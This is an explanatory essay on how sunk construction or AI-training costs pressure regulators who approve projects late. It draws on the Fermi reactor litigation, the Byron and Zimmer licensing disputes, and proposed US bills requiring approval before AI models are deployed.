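# Sunk-cost pressure on regulators when approval comes after expensive construction or AI training

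## Why a finished project is harder to refuse

Some projects need official permission to operate, but regulators decide whether to grant it only after the developer has spent most of the money. The standard example is nuclear reactors, which American companies for decades built before obtaining the right to run them. Several proposals now before the US Congress would apply the same sequence to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which companies would train at great expense before asking to release them. A regulator who decides this late is judging a finished product rather than a plan, so refusal looks wasteful. It is important to distinguish cases where refusal is wasteful from those where it only feels that way.

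### Permission to build and permission to run

Under two-step licensing, the regulator first grants a permit to build the plant and later decides whether to license its operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires only a preliminary design for the construction permit. For the operating licence, a company must submit a final safety report with the finished design and emergency procedures, according to the Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The regulator therefore knows more at the later decision, which is the best argument for making it late.

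Since 1989 American companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which is granted before construction and allows them to build a reactor and to run it if it matches the specification. The older route, which licenses construction and operation separately, remains open. According to the think tank Third Way, 98% of the reactors operating in the United States were licensed that way, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has received a new construction permit application from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, for its Clinch River site.

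In AI, the expensive step is the training run, the computation that produces a model. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the most capable systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time. If trends continue, he expects single runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. A government can require a developer to get approval before the run starts (permission to train) or after the money is spent, before the developer releases the model or puts it to use (permission to deploy).

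Training an AI model is less clearly separate from deploying it than building a reactor is from running it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper that considers licences at both stages, notes that companies often use a model internally and test it on a small scale before any wide release, and that thieves can steal it in the meantime. A trained model can therefore do damage before it is released, unlike a reactor that has no fuel.

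Most official proposals have nonetheless concerned deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, both tied licensing to checks before deployment when they supported it before the US Senate. Most of the bills of late 2026 do the same. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a MONITOR Act that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act under which government evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the draft's backers, wants companies to show their homework before their systems "go into wide use" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

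The SAFE AI Act would also let officials demand limits on what goes into developing a model, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. But a law that requires permission only to deploy has no counterpart to the construction permit, so the developer would pay the whole cost of training before any official had to approve anything.

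### What past spending should count for

A sunk cost is money already spent that no present decision can recover. Standard economic advice is to ignore it and weigh only the costs and benefits still to come. Governments have written this advice into their manuals. Under the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), federal analysts were to disregard sunk costs and use past experience only to estimate future costs and benefits. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016) likewise limits economic appraisals to costs about which decisions can still be made.

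Suppose a plant costs 5 billion dollars to build and, if it runs, will produce electricity worth 6 billion in today's money over its lifetime, after fuel, wages and upkeep. Running the plant also brings expected harm, which is the damage from each possible accident multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of an accident that does 300 billion dollars of damage is an expected harm of 3 billion.

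A regulator who applies a cost-benefit test approves the plant when its future benefits exceed its future costs, including expected harm. Before construction, society would gain 6 billion from the plant and pay 5 billion to build it, so the regulator should refuse if expected harm exceeds 1 billion. After construction, the 5 billion is spent whatever the regulator decides. Society would still gain 6 billion but has nothing more to pay, so the regulator should refuse only if expected harm exceeds 6 billion.

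The threshold for refusal has risen from 1 billion to 6 billion without anyone committing the sunk-cost fallacy. It rises gradually, by one billion for each billion the developer spends.

| Spent so far (billions) | Still to spend | Refuse if expected harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose a plant has an expected harm of 3 billion, and building and running it would leave society 2 billion worse off overall. The regulator should refuse it before construction. Once the plant is built, running it still leaves society 2 billion worse off than if it had never been built, but closing it leaves society 5 billion worse off, so the regulator should then approve it.

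Real cases have complications that mostly lower this threshold. If the owner can sell the turbines and the site for 1 billion, that part of the money was never sunk, and the threshold for the finished plant falls to 5 billion. Similarly, an AI company barred from releasing a model can use its chips for other work, so it loses the computing time, electricity and salaries that went into the training run but keeps the data centre.

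A regulator can also withhold approval until a project is made safer. Suppose a finished plant would bring 6 billion in benefits and 7 billion in expected harm, and another 2 billion of safety equipment would cut the harm to 1 billion. The plant should not run as it stands, but with the equipment it is worth a net 3 billion, so the sensible ruling is to require the equipment before the plant opens. For AI models, Belfield suggests that a regulator could similarly ask for more tests, more safeguards around the model or further training.

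### Where the fallacy comes in

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it, and psychologists have studied it at length. It pushes the threshold higher still. Imagine a regulator who cannot quite let go of the 5 billion and treats a fifth of it as something that approval would rescue. In that regulator's mind, refusal now throws away 7 billion: the real 6 billion of future output and 1 billion of regret. A plant with an expected harm of 6.5 billion would get its licence and would lose half a billion from that day on, even leaving the construction bill aside. (The fifth is an invented figure. A regulator who gave past spending its full weight would not refuse until harm passed 11 billion.)

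This makes the effect hard for outsiders to detect. When the harm is between 1 and 6 billion, even a regulator that ignored past spending would reject the plan but approve the finished plant, so critics are wrong to infer from such an approval, as they often do, that past spending swayed the agency. Approval is evidence of the fallacy only when the harm exceeds 6 billion, and estimates of the harm from rare accidents are seldom accurate enough to show whether it does.

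Escalation of commitment, which is closely related to the sunk-cost effect, means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one is already committed to it. It applies most obviously to the owner, who has to decide each year whether to keep paying for the project. An agency that issued the construction permit also has an earlier decision to defend, even though the money spent was not its own.

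### Blame, bankruptcy and lobbying

A regulator can be immune to the sunk-cost effect and still find a finished plant hard to refuse.

One reason is that officials fear blame for a wasted asset. An official who rejects a finished plant leaves an empty building that the public will see for decades, which doesn't happen when the official rejects a plan. The harm from a wrong approval is only probable, and it may come long after the official has retired. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), warned that no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant". Blame for a wasted plant hurts the official's career, but that harm should not count in deciding what is good for the public.

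Only part of the loss from an owner's threatened bankruptcy should count in the regulator's decision. An owner who borrowed to build may be unable to repay without the plant's revenue, and will tell the regulator so. Most of that loss has already happened, and bankruptcy settles whether shareholders, lenders or customers bear it. The Office of Management and Budget told analysts to leave such pure transfers out of the total and to report separately who gains and who loses. The forward-looking comparison should include any new damage. If the same company supplies power to a whole region, and its collapse would disrupt that supply at a cost of half a billion, the threshold should rise from 6 billion to 6.5 billion, though the owner has every reason to exaggerate that cost.

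People who depend on the project also lobby for its approval. By the time it is built, the workers, who were only a projection before construction, have moved house, suppliers have contracts, and a town has budgeted for the tax revenue. Some of their potential losses are real and new, such as the cost of moving again, but the regulator has already counted others, since the customers' electricity is part of the 6 billion. Under the same budget office guidance, analysts generally had to assume that the workers would find jobs elsewhere.

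Lobbying over one finished asset also differs from lobbying over the rules. Hashim (2026) complained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the AI company Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company can put this ordinary kind of pressure on legislators without having a half-built plant or a trained model.

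Changing one fact at a time can separate these forces. If the plant had cost nothing to build, there would be no sunk-cost effect, but the town would lobby just as hard. If the owner were very rich, the threat of bankruptcy would disappear, but the fear of blame would remain. In both cases the plant would still yield 6 billion, and the cost-benefit threshold would still be about 6 billion.

### Building early on purpose

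A developer can anticipate this. In the example of the plant with an expected harm of 3 billion, suppose that the developer collects the 6 billion and the neighbours bear the harm. A regulator who reviewed the plant honestly before construction would refuse it, but the same regulator, reasoning just as well, will approve it if it has already been built. The developer then makes a profit of 1 billion, while society as a whole loses 2 billion. Even a partly built plant can be enough, because once the developer has spent more than 2 billion, the threshold passes 3 billion and the cost-benefit test favours finishing the job.

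The temptation depends on how sure the developer can be of the outcome. If it stakes 5 billion of its own money on a return of 6 billion, the gamble pays only while the chance of refusal is below one in six, so a regulator who occasionally refuses is quite a strong deterrent. But if the developer can charge 3 billion to its customers whatever the regulator decides, it risks only 2 billion, and the gamble pays until the chance of refusal reaches two in three.

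The regulator could announce that it will apply the 1 billion threshold to every plant, built or not. If developers believe the announcement, nobody builds a plant that would fail the test, and the policy costs nothing. If a developer builds one anyway, keeping the promise means giving up 3 billion of net benefit, and the regulator will want to make an exception. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. There is still a good argument for refusing the plant, based on the effect on future projects rather than money already spent. If the refusal deters two more plants like it, society avoids two losses of 2 billion each, which is more than the 3 billion it gives up. The 6 billion threshold is therefore right only when the decision won't influence other developers.

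Regulators can also limit how much a developer spends before the decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may allow some site work before it decides on a construction permit, but the work can't include anything related to nuclear safety. The company must restore the site if the commission denies the permit.

Not every developer that builds early is trying to pressure the regulator. Designs improve during construction, and a developer that trains an AI model without asking may have no legal duty to ask. Late review can also be worthwhile, because it lets the regulator use what the project has revealed. Suppose a plant costs 5 billion to build and would bring 6 billion in benefits. There is a 10% chance that it would also do 20 billion of damage, and only a finished plant will show whether it is harmful. The expected harm is 2 billion, which exceeds the net benefit of 1 billion, so a regulator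 that could decide only once, before construction, would have to refuse. If a later review would reliably stop the dangerous version, the project is worth building, because a 90% chance of 6 billion is worth 5.4 billion, more than the plant costs. If the regulator will approve the plant regardless, the project has an expected loss of 1 billion. The case for deciding late therefore depends on the regulator's ability to refuse.

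### When the law allows only safety to count

The argument so far assumes that the regulator is allowed to weigh costs against benefits, but many safety regulators are not. Under the American atomic energy law that the U.S. Supreme Court examined in 1961, the agency had to find that running a reactor would give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Neither the 5 billion nor the 6 billion is part of that test, so the acceptable level of risk is the same whether the plant is finished or still a drawing. In the 1961 case, the government and the developer both conceded that the agency had no authority to consider the developer's investment when it decided on the operating licence.

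A safety-only law excludes the sunk-cost effect, the fear of blame, the owner's solvency and the town's jobs from the decision. It also excludes the legitimate consideration that a finished plant offers 6 billion of benefit for no further construction cost. The law can therefore keep a plant closed even if it would pass a cost-benefit test.

In practice, words like "adequate" call for judgement, and an official who dreads leaving an expensive project unused can read borderline evidence generously without mentioning money. The written decision will then contain only findings about safety, and a court or historian can't easily tell whether past spending influenced them. The AI proposals raise the same difficulty. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. An official could take "unacceptably"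 to mean above a fixed level of risk, or to mean more risk than a finished and valuable model is worth.

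## The Fermi reactor and the 1961 Supreme Court ruling

The safety-only law came before the Supreme Court in 1961 in a dispute over a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had let a company start building the reactor before anyone could show that it would be safe to run. Three labour unions argued that the Commission would find it very hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent its money. The Commission replied that it would feel no such pressure.

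### A permit with the safety questions open

The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) was a consortium of 21 utilities and manufacturers led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison. In January 1956 it applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. A breeder makes at least as much fuel as it uses, because stray neutrons turn a surrounding blanket of ordinary uranium into plutonium. A fast breeder also lacks the water or other material that slows the neutrons in most reactors. PRDC planned to cool the reactor with liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

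Engineers had little experience with such machines. In November 1955 a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test, and its nuclear reaction had sometimes sped up as it got hotter, when it should have slowed down for safety. On 6 June 1956 the Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote that there was too little information to be sure PRDC could run its reactor at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. They doubted that experiments would settle the matter by the time the company meant to apply for an operating licence. One member, Harvey Brooks of Harvard, was most troubled that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies produce surprises, which can be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

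According to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, part of a history published by the NRC, the Commission's staff agreed that information was missing but expected research to supply it. At the start of August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would ordinarily want reasonable assurance of safety first. But he thought that waiting might delay "a very important program" and that the chances of solving the problems were good. Thomas Murray voted against because the safety committee had not changed its view. The Commission issued the permit on 4 August, on the condition that PRDC could not run the reactor until it had shown that the final design would not endanger the public.

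Some of the pressure on the Commission predated construction. The Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and its chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private companies to build the reactors. In June, while PRDC's application was still pending, he told a congressional subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony. By then PRDC had spent $8 million, but Strauss would have wanted the project to go ahead even if it had spent nothing. Any leniency the Commission showed later might therefore have come from its enthusiasm for the industry rather than the sunk cost.

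### The unions object

On 31 August 1956 three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the Commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They also had political reasons, since it was an election year and organised labour wanted a larger role for publicly owned power. The Commission granted the hearing but let construction continue. The hearing lasted from January to August 1957, and the Commission did not issue its final decision until May 1959. While the case was pending, the unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, complained that building was "going on apace". PRDC therefore kept spending money while the Commission was supposed to be considering the influence of that spending.

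In its final decision, the Commission stressed that PRDC had known from the start that it was taking a large financial risk, because it might never get an operating licence. The Commission called the idea that this risk would create pressure "quite absurd".

Strauss's own conduct in 1957 suggests otherwise. The Commission had promised PRDC up to $4.45 million worth of research, training and other help, but a congressional committee refused to authorise the money, partly because the reactor might turn out to be unsafe. Strauss protested that PRDC had already spent "very substantial sums" in reliance on the promise and that justice entitled it to the help. He was defending a subsidy rather than an operating licence, he insisted that the contract settled no safety question, and he later withdrew from the case. Even so, while the hearing was still under way, the head of the agency had treated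 the company's past spending as a claim on the government.

### The appeal court sides with the unions

Everyone agreed that the Commission had to find the reactor safe before it licensed operation. The unions argued in court that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the same finding before construction. In June 1960 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with them by two votes to one in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*.

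Judge Henry Edgerton, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Commission had weakened its finding. In 1958 it had found reasonable assurance that PRDC could run a reactor of this general type at the site without undue risk. In 1959 it added the words "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". Edgerton read the new wording as a prediction that research would succeed, which he thought the act did not allow. About two million people lived within 30 miles of Lagoona Beach, and he also held that Congress had not meant to allow a reactor near so many people without compelling reasons.

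Edgerton's ruling depended on what would happen after construction. An unused reactor is no more dangerous than any other large building, so the unions could sue only if the permit was likely to lead to a licence. Edgerton thought this highly probable. Successful research could have led to a licence too, so that probability alone does not prove that spending would sway the Commission. But he also argued that if a company invested enormous sums without assurance of safety, the pressure to let it operate "will be great and may be irresistible". PRDC estimated its costs at $44,020,000, and the Commission expected them to be higher.

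Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, dissented. He saw no evidence for the prediction and thought 40 or 50 million dollars a small stake for the industrial giants behind PRDC. He conceded that a large investment might subtly influence the licensing of a radio or television station, but he could not believe that commissioners under oath would allow a dangerous reactor to run for the sake of brick and steel. PRDC might end up owning a "white elephant", he wrote, as one of the unproductive steps that research involves. The sponsors' wealth is a good answer to the worry that they would plead bankruptcy, but it matters less to an agency that fears embarrassment, since the public can see an idle reactor however rich its owners are.

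The court ordered PRDC to stop building within fifteen days, but the company won a stay while it and the government appealed.

### Senator Humphrey's amendment

The judges also disagreed about a Senate exchange in July 1954, during debate on the act. Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed that the Commission issue no construction permit until it had completed the procedures for a licence application. He feared that once a company had invested heavily under its permit, there would be "considerable pressure, and justifiably so" to let it operate. His proposal resembled the combined licence that American companies could seek from 1989.

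The words "justifiably so" suggest that Humphrey saw the pressure as more than weakness in officials. A company that had built with the government's permission would have a fair grievance if the government then refused to let it operate, and he wanted to prevent that grievance. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a licence and a construction permit were equivalent, and Humphrey withdrew the amendment.

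Industry also disliked this gap in the bill. Witnesses, including one for the group that became PRDC, told Congress that it was unfair to let a company build a reactor and then deny it the right to run it. Humphrey expected the Commission to give way, while the companies worried that it would not. An early, binding decision on safety would have met both concerns, but Congress kept the two steps.

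### The Supreme Court reverses

On 12 June 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the appeal court's ruling by seven votes to two. This decision also came late, since PRDC had filled the reactor's main cooling system with sodium the previous December, according to the NRC's *Fermi* page.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, found that the act clearly required a company to obtain a permit, build its plant and then apply for a licence. The Commission needed some assurance of safety before construction but could wait to make a definitive finding until it decided on the licence. Brennan thought this sensible because the technology was changing fast and engineers might solve a problem during construction. The Commission had used the same procedure for nine reactors, and Congress had known about it and had not changed it. Brennan also concluded that the exchange between Senators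 Humphrey and Hickenlooper was about notice and hearings, not the standard of safety.

He then addressed the fear that the Commission would be unable to ignore PRDC's investment. He wrote that the company had built at its own risk and had accepted that all its funds might "go for naught". The Commission had conceded that it had no authority to consider the investment when ruling on the licence. Before running the reactor, PRDC would have to file a full report on its hazards, the safety committee would report publicly, and the unions could contest the licence at a hearing and afterwards in court. The company could then raise the power only in steps, with a public hearing before each, until it reached 100,000 kilowatts. He concluded that the Court could not assume the Commission would exceed its powers.

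The company's acceptance of the risk is a good answer to Humphrey's "justifiably so", since a company that knowingly risks its money has no grounds for complaint if it loses it. But this doesn't change the forward-looking comparison, because a finished reactor is worth the same whoever paid for it. The Commission's concession meant that it could not openly weigh the investment, but it could still interpret borderline evidence in the company's favor.

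The plan to raise power in steps was a more practical safeguard. The Commission could learn how the reactor behaved at low power, when an accident would do less damage, and refusing one increase would be easier than refusing the whole licence. But PRDC would have paid for construction before any of these hearings, so the steps did not reduce the sunk cost.

Burger and Brennan both relied on review by the courts, but that review was weaker than it sounded. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case as solicitor general, had privately told Senator Clinton Anderson that judges had no power to second-guess the Commission on disputed questions of safety. The Commission could therefore make mistakes, in his words, "which no one else can correct".

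Justice William O. Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He argued that the act required the Commission to make a safety finding before construction, and that it had not done so. The Commission had admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. Douglas wrote that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public.

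He traced this momentum to the desire to salvage the investment and to the agency's reluctance to be "the architect of a 'white elephant'". Wanting to salvage an investment can be partly reasonable, but the fear of a white elephant concerns only the agency's reputation. Burger had used the same phrase a year earlier, but he meant that PRDC would be left with the white elephant. Brennan's points about risk and legal authority mainly address the company's money and hardly address the agency's embarrassment.

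This was the Commission's first contested licensing case, so neither Douglas nor Brennan could cite an earlier one to show whether it would refuse a license after expensive construction. The majority applied the usual legal presumption that officials will obey the law, which is weak evidence of how they act under pressure.

### The Commission's staff on the same problem

Atomic Energy Commission staff took the danger more seriously than the Commission's public statements suggested. In an internal memo, they analysed what a construction permit was for and why people distrusted it. The memo has no legible date, but it appears to count the PRDC permit among those already in force, which would place it after 4 August 1956. It describes opposition to permits as something to expect and cites no court ruling, so the staff probably wrote it before the appeal court's decision in June 1960.

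The staff wrote that a construction permit had two purposes. It gave the company some assurance that its plans were good enough to earn a licence, so that it was less likely to spend a fortune and then be turned away. It also protected the public, because officials examined the plans before the company spent large sums. Otherwise the Commission might license a project of doubtful safety under pressure from, or on behalf of, someone who had already paid for it. The commissioners called such pressure absurd in 1959, but their staff considered it one of the reasons to have construction permits.

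The two purposes were compatible as long as officials finished studying the hazards before they issued a permit. But companies needed some assurance early, partly for financial reasons, when much of the safety information did not yet exist. So the Commission began issuing permits on condition that the information would follow. From then on, anything that made a company more confident of getting its licence also gave the public more reason to think that the conditions would not matter.

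The Commission answered that safety always came before any claim the company might have. It saw a conditional permit as little more than legal permission to gamble, and held that responsible businessmen who understood the gamble could not complain if they lost. Brennan relied on much the same reasoning in 1961. The staff were willing to accept its logic but thought members of the public could doubt it in good faith, especially as the Commission's membership and policies might change before a plant was finished. By December 1958, when the Commission first ruled on the unions' objections, Vance was the only commissioner still deciding the case who had voted on the original permit. People who expected the Commission to give way at the end would naturally try to stop a project at the beginning.

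To deal with this, the staff proposed reviews during construction. The permit would name the features whose safety was in doubt, and officials would review each one before the company committed money to anything it could not later correct. For very doubtful projects, they could add regular reviews to catch new problems. If a review found a fault serious enough to prevent a licence, the Commission would suspend the permit or stop spending on that part of the plant until the company had solved the problem.

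Under a cost-benefit test, a regulator needs stronger grounds to refuse approval the more the developer has already spent. The law did not let the Commission apply such a test, but the Commission would still have faced less pressure in an early review, because less money would have been at stake. The same reasoning would apply to checks partway through an AI training run.

The staff saw advantages for the company too. It would lose less money if its design failed. It would also lose the chance to gamble on a finished plant, but a sponsor who cared about safety should not want that chance. Officials could stop trying to judge problems before they had the data. And because suspension would automatically follow a failed review, nobody could mistake the permit for a promise of a licence.

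They acknowledged the drawbacks. It would rarely be easy to say in advance which features needed a review or when. If the public could contest each favourable finding, opponents could use every review to delay a project at great cost. Companies might object that the permit had lost still more of its value. The public would not be wholly satisfied either, since a company could still spend a lot before anyone had found its project safe.

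PRDC's case supports the worry about delay. Its one contested review took 28 months from the start of the hearing to the final decision, and several reviews at that pace could have halted the work for years. The safety committee also wanted results from EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that the Commission did not expect to operate until 1959, while PRDC hoped to be running its own reactor in 1959 or 1960. Honest reviewers looking at the parts in doubt before PRDC built them might have had to conclude that the company should wait.

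The staff's plan would have made PRDC pass reviews before it went on spending, but the company never faced them. Instead, from December 1958 the Commission required PRDC to report every three months on the safety research, and it kept the power to reopen the case. The reports gave officials information, but construction continued unless they intervened.

### The licence and the meltdown

PRDC's operators first achieved a chain reaction on 23 August 1963, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. They then ran the reactor at very low power for more than two years. According to the NRC, they took it above 1 megawatt of heat only after it received its licence for high-power operation in December 1965. The first fuel core allowed a maximum of 200 megawatts.

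In October 1966, during an increase in power, a zirconium plate at the bottom of the reactor vessel came loose. It blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel, which began to melt. The operators shut the reactor down by hand. According to Michigan News Source, no elevated radiation escaped and nobody reported an injury. Repairs and investigation took almost four years. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972, according to the Decommissioning Collaborative's *Fermi 1*.

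The reactor's slow start gives the majority some support. More than nine years passed between the construction permit and the high-power licence, and the reactor ran for a long time at lower power, where a mistake would have done less harm. An agency desperate to rescue the investment could have moved faster. But delaying a licence is easier than refusing one, because refusal would leave the owners with an expensive reactor they could not use. Edgerton was right that the permit would lead to a licence, though it would also have done so if the reactor had passed an honest review.

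The meltdown is poor evidence that past spending swayed the Commission. A loose plate caused it, not the instability with rising temperature that had dominated the argument in 1956. The accident fits Brooks's warning about trivial details much better, and it strengthens the case for first testing a prototype somewhere remote. The record would support Douglas only if it showed that officials knew of a serious weakness in 1965 and ignored it because PRDC had already built the plant, and nothing about the accident suggests that they did. The Commission never had to turn down a finished reactor that it believed to be unsafe, so the Fermi case left the dispute between Brennan and Douglas unresolved.

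## Byron and Zimmer, two reactors that failed review near completion

In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came much closer to rejecting a reactor at two nearly finished plants in the Midwest than its predecessor had in the Fermi dispute. At Byron, in Illinois, a licensing board refused an operating licence in January 1984 and granted it nine months later. At Zimmer, in Ohio, the commissioners halted safety-related construction in November 1982, and the owners eventually converted the plant to burn coal. The main worry at both plants was bad workmanship that the builders' own inspectors might have missed or hidden.

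### Why the board refused Byron

Because the Commission's inspectors cannot check every weld and cable in a reactor, its rules make the owner responsible for quality assurance, which means checking safety-related work and recording the checks. Commonwealth Edison, the utility building two reactors at Byron, left much of the quality assurance to its contractors, as the rules allowed.

In spring 1982 a team from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office examined the Byron site. John Streeter, who later oversaw the project for the agency, explained in the Commission's *Discussion/Possible Vote on Full Power Operating License for Byron-1* (1985) that trouble at Zimmer had prompted the visit. The team found no serious construction defects, but contractors could not show that their inspectors were qualified. At Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor, three of the nine inspectors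 whose records the team read had no evaluation sheet, and one had no record of an examination or a work sample. Hunter Corporation, which installed the pipes, had gaps in its records for two of seven inspectors. If these inspectors were not competent, anything they had approved could be faulty.

Local groups, including the League of Women Voters in nearby Rockford, argued this point at hearings in 1983. A former Hunter inspector testified that supervisors had told inspectors to leave misplaced pipe supports out of their reports, on the understanding that someone would deal with them later. He had no evidence that anyone recorded the misplaced supports he found.

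On 13 January 1984 the licensing board refused Byron's licence. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff counted eight disputed issues, of which Commonwealth Edison had won seven and lost only quality assurance. The board said that Hatfield's "long and bad quality assurance history" left it without confidence in the electrical work. But it did not think the company incapable of doing better, and said the job had "simply got ahead" of Commonwealth Edison, which was now "catching up".

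The board could have postponed its decision until the company finished rechecking the work. Instead it refused at once, calling this the remedy "least harsh to the Applicant". The company could appeal a refusal immediately, whereas a postponement might leave it with a finished plant and no ruling to appeal against. The board cited "the impending completion of construction at Byron" as a reason not to wait, so the approaching end of construction pushed it towards an outright refusal.

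By then Commonwealth Edison had held Byron's construction permits for eight years. According to TIME's *Nuclear Fissures* (1984), the owners of Marble Hill, an Indiana plant that copied Byron's design, had spent about $2.5 billion by that same month, and the plant was only half finished. Byron was much nearer completion, so it had probably also cost billions.

### New evidence and a licence

Commonwealth Edison asked an appeal board to overturn the refusal, and the local groups asked the board to uphold it. The board did neither in its order of 7 May (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984). The local groups had conceded that nobody had shown an uncorrected defect that might affect safety, and the company argued that it should therefore get its licence. The board disagreed because inspectors of doubtful competence might have missed such defects, and it would not license a plant with a "cloud"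 over its construction.

But the appeal board also thought the licensing board had gone too far. An outright refusal would have been justified only if the company could not fix the failings or overcome the doubt they had created, and the licensing board had not found that. It had also ruled only weeks before the results of the company's rechecks were due. The appeal board therefore sent the case back for another hearing. It rejected the company's request for a different licensing board, and it would not let the Commission's staff settle the matter in private, because the local groups were entitled to "their day in court".

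The company had begun the rechecks in March 1983. For most contractors it chose every fifth inspector from a list, and the Commission's resident inspector added at least three more from each firm. Properly certified inspectors then re-examined all the accessible work that each person had approved in the first three months on the job. An inspector passed if they agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on measurable features, such as dimensions, and 90% of those on the appearance of welds. If he failed, they rechecked his next three months. If he failed again, they rechecked all his remaining work of that kind and enlarged the sample of inspectors by half. Streeter put the total at a couple of hundred thousand reinspections.

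*Review of ALAB-793* (Fitzgerald, 1985) gave the commissioners the appeal board's account of the results of rechecking inspectors' work. Every sampled inspector from Hatfield, Hunter and Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory passed on measurable features. Five failed on welds, three of them from the laboratory. Four of the five had done no later inspections to recheck, so the company tested substitutes, who passed. The fifth failed again, so the company rechecked the rest of his accessible work and that of every colleague who had inspected accessible welds. All the colleagues passed.

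The rechecks had also found many discrepancies in the plant itself. Sargent & Lundy, the engineering firm that designed Byron, judged that none of them affected safety. The company repaired every one that violated the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, and repaired the others or accepted them as they were.

On 16 October 1984 the licensing board that had refused Byron found the inspectors competent and authorised the licence. At the end of the month the company received permission to load fuel and run the first reactor at up to 5% of full power. The appeal board upheld the decision on 20 December, and the commissioners approved full power on 12 February 1985.

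### Whether the money mattered at Byron

The two boards' stated reasons for the reversal concern the inspectors' competence and the importance of the faults they missed. The licensing board had refused for lack of evidence and changed its mind when it received that evidence. The company had described its pass marks at a hearing in August 1983, before the refusal, so nobody could have lowered them afterwards to rescue the plant.

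Neither board weighed the money already invested in the plant. The January decision mentioned "costs and scheduling considerations" only in finding that the company's own quality staff were sufficiently independent of them. In May the appeal board said that the public would benefit from a quick resolution, the closest it came to acknowledging the expense of an idle plant. The licensing board refused to hear the local groups' arguments about the company's finances, the need for Byron's electricity and the alternatives to it. The law's focus on safety therefore excluded economic arguments against the plant as well as the argument that it was already built.

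The rechecks could still have been lenient. Hatfield's and Hunter's own staff rechecked their firms' work, and some knew whose work they were judging. The appeal board had asked whether these employees might protect each other. The firm that had designed the plant also decided which faults were harmless. The Commission's design inspectors had raised concerns about that firm's work too, and the company had to hire another engineering firm, Bechtel, to review three of the plant's systems. Bechtel's review led to no significant design changes. A witness for the local groups doubted that a test of inspectors revealed much about construction quality, and the licensing board agreed that its value for that purpose was limited.

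The safety evidence is enough to explain the board's reversal. Some 200,000 rechecks had found no fault that the engineers thought important, so a board that cared nothing for the investment could have reached the same result. A board anxious to save an expensive plant might still have found that evidence easier to accept.

### What went wrong at Zimmer

Cincinnati Gas & Electric got a permit to build the Zimmer reactor in 1972. Its problems came to light almost by accident, according to TIME's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*. In 1979 the company hired a private detective, Thomas Applegate, to investigate doctored timecards. He concluded that careless construction was the greater danger. The company ignored him and fired him in 1980. When he went to the Commission, its first investigation found nothing wrong.

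After complaints from workers and a campaign group, a second investigation in early 1981 found that the company had violated twelve of the Commission's eighteen quality assurance criteria. The company paid a $200,000 penalty for failures that included false records and harassment of inspectors. It also agreed to reform its procedures and check the work already done.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982) lists many faults found in the checks. Welders had used unqualified procedures, about 2,400 feet of small pipe had doubtful heat treatment, and some stainless steel pipes might contain the wrong kind of weld metal. By the end of September 1982 the company had recorded about 4,200 departures from requirements and decided what to do about only 800 of them. It was redoing roughly 70% of the structural welds before it had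 finished checking the steel underneath, so it risked having to redo them again. The new procedures were failing too, and in one case unqualified clerks were doing quality work that the rules reserved for welding engineers.

On 12 November 1982 the commissioners stopped all safety-related construction, including repairs. They wrote that the plant was "of indeterminate quality". Before work could resume, the company had to have outsiders review its management and consider whether to hand over the running of the project. The regional administrator then had to approve a plan for verifying the existing construction, with an outside audit, and another for completing the plant.

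Two of the five commissioners dissented. John Ahearne objected only to the immediate halt. Thomas Roberts thought the order was "primarily punitive". He objected that the plant was "approximately 98 percent complete", that the company had just offered to make most of the same changes, and that hearings on the order might drag on.

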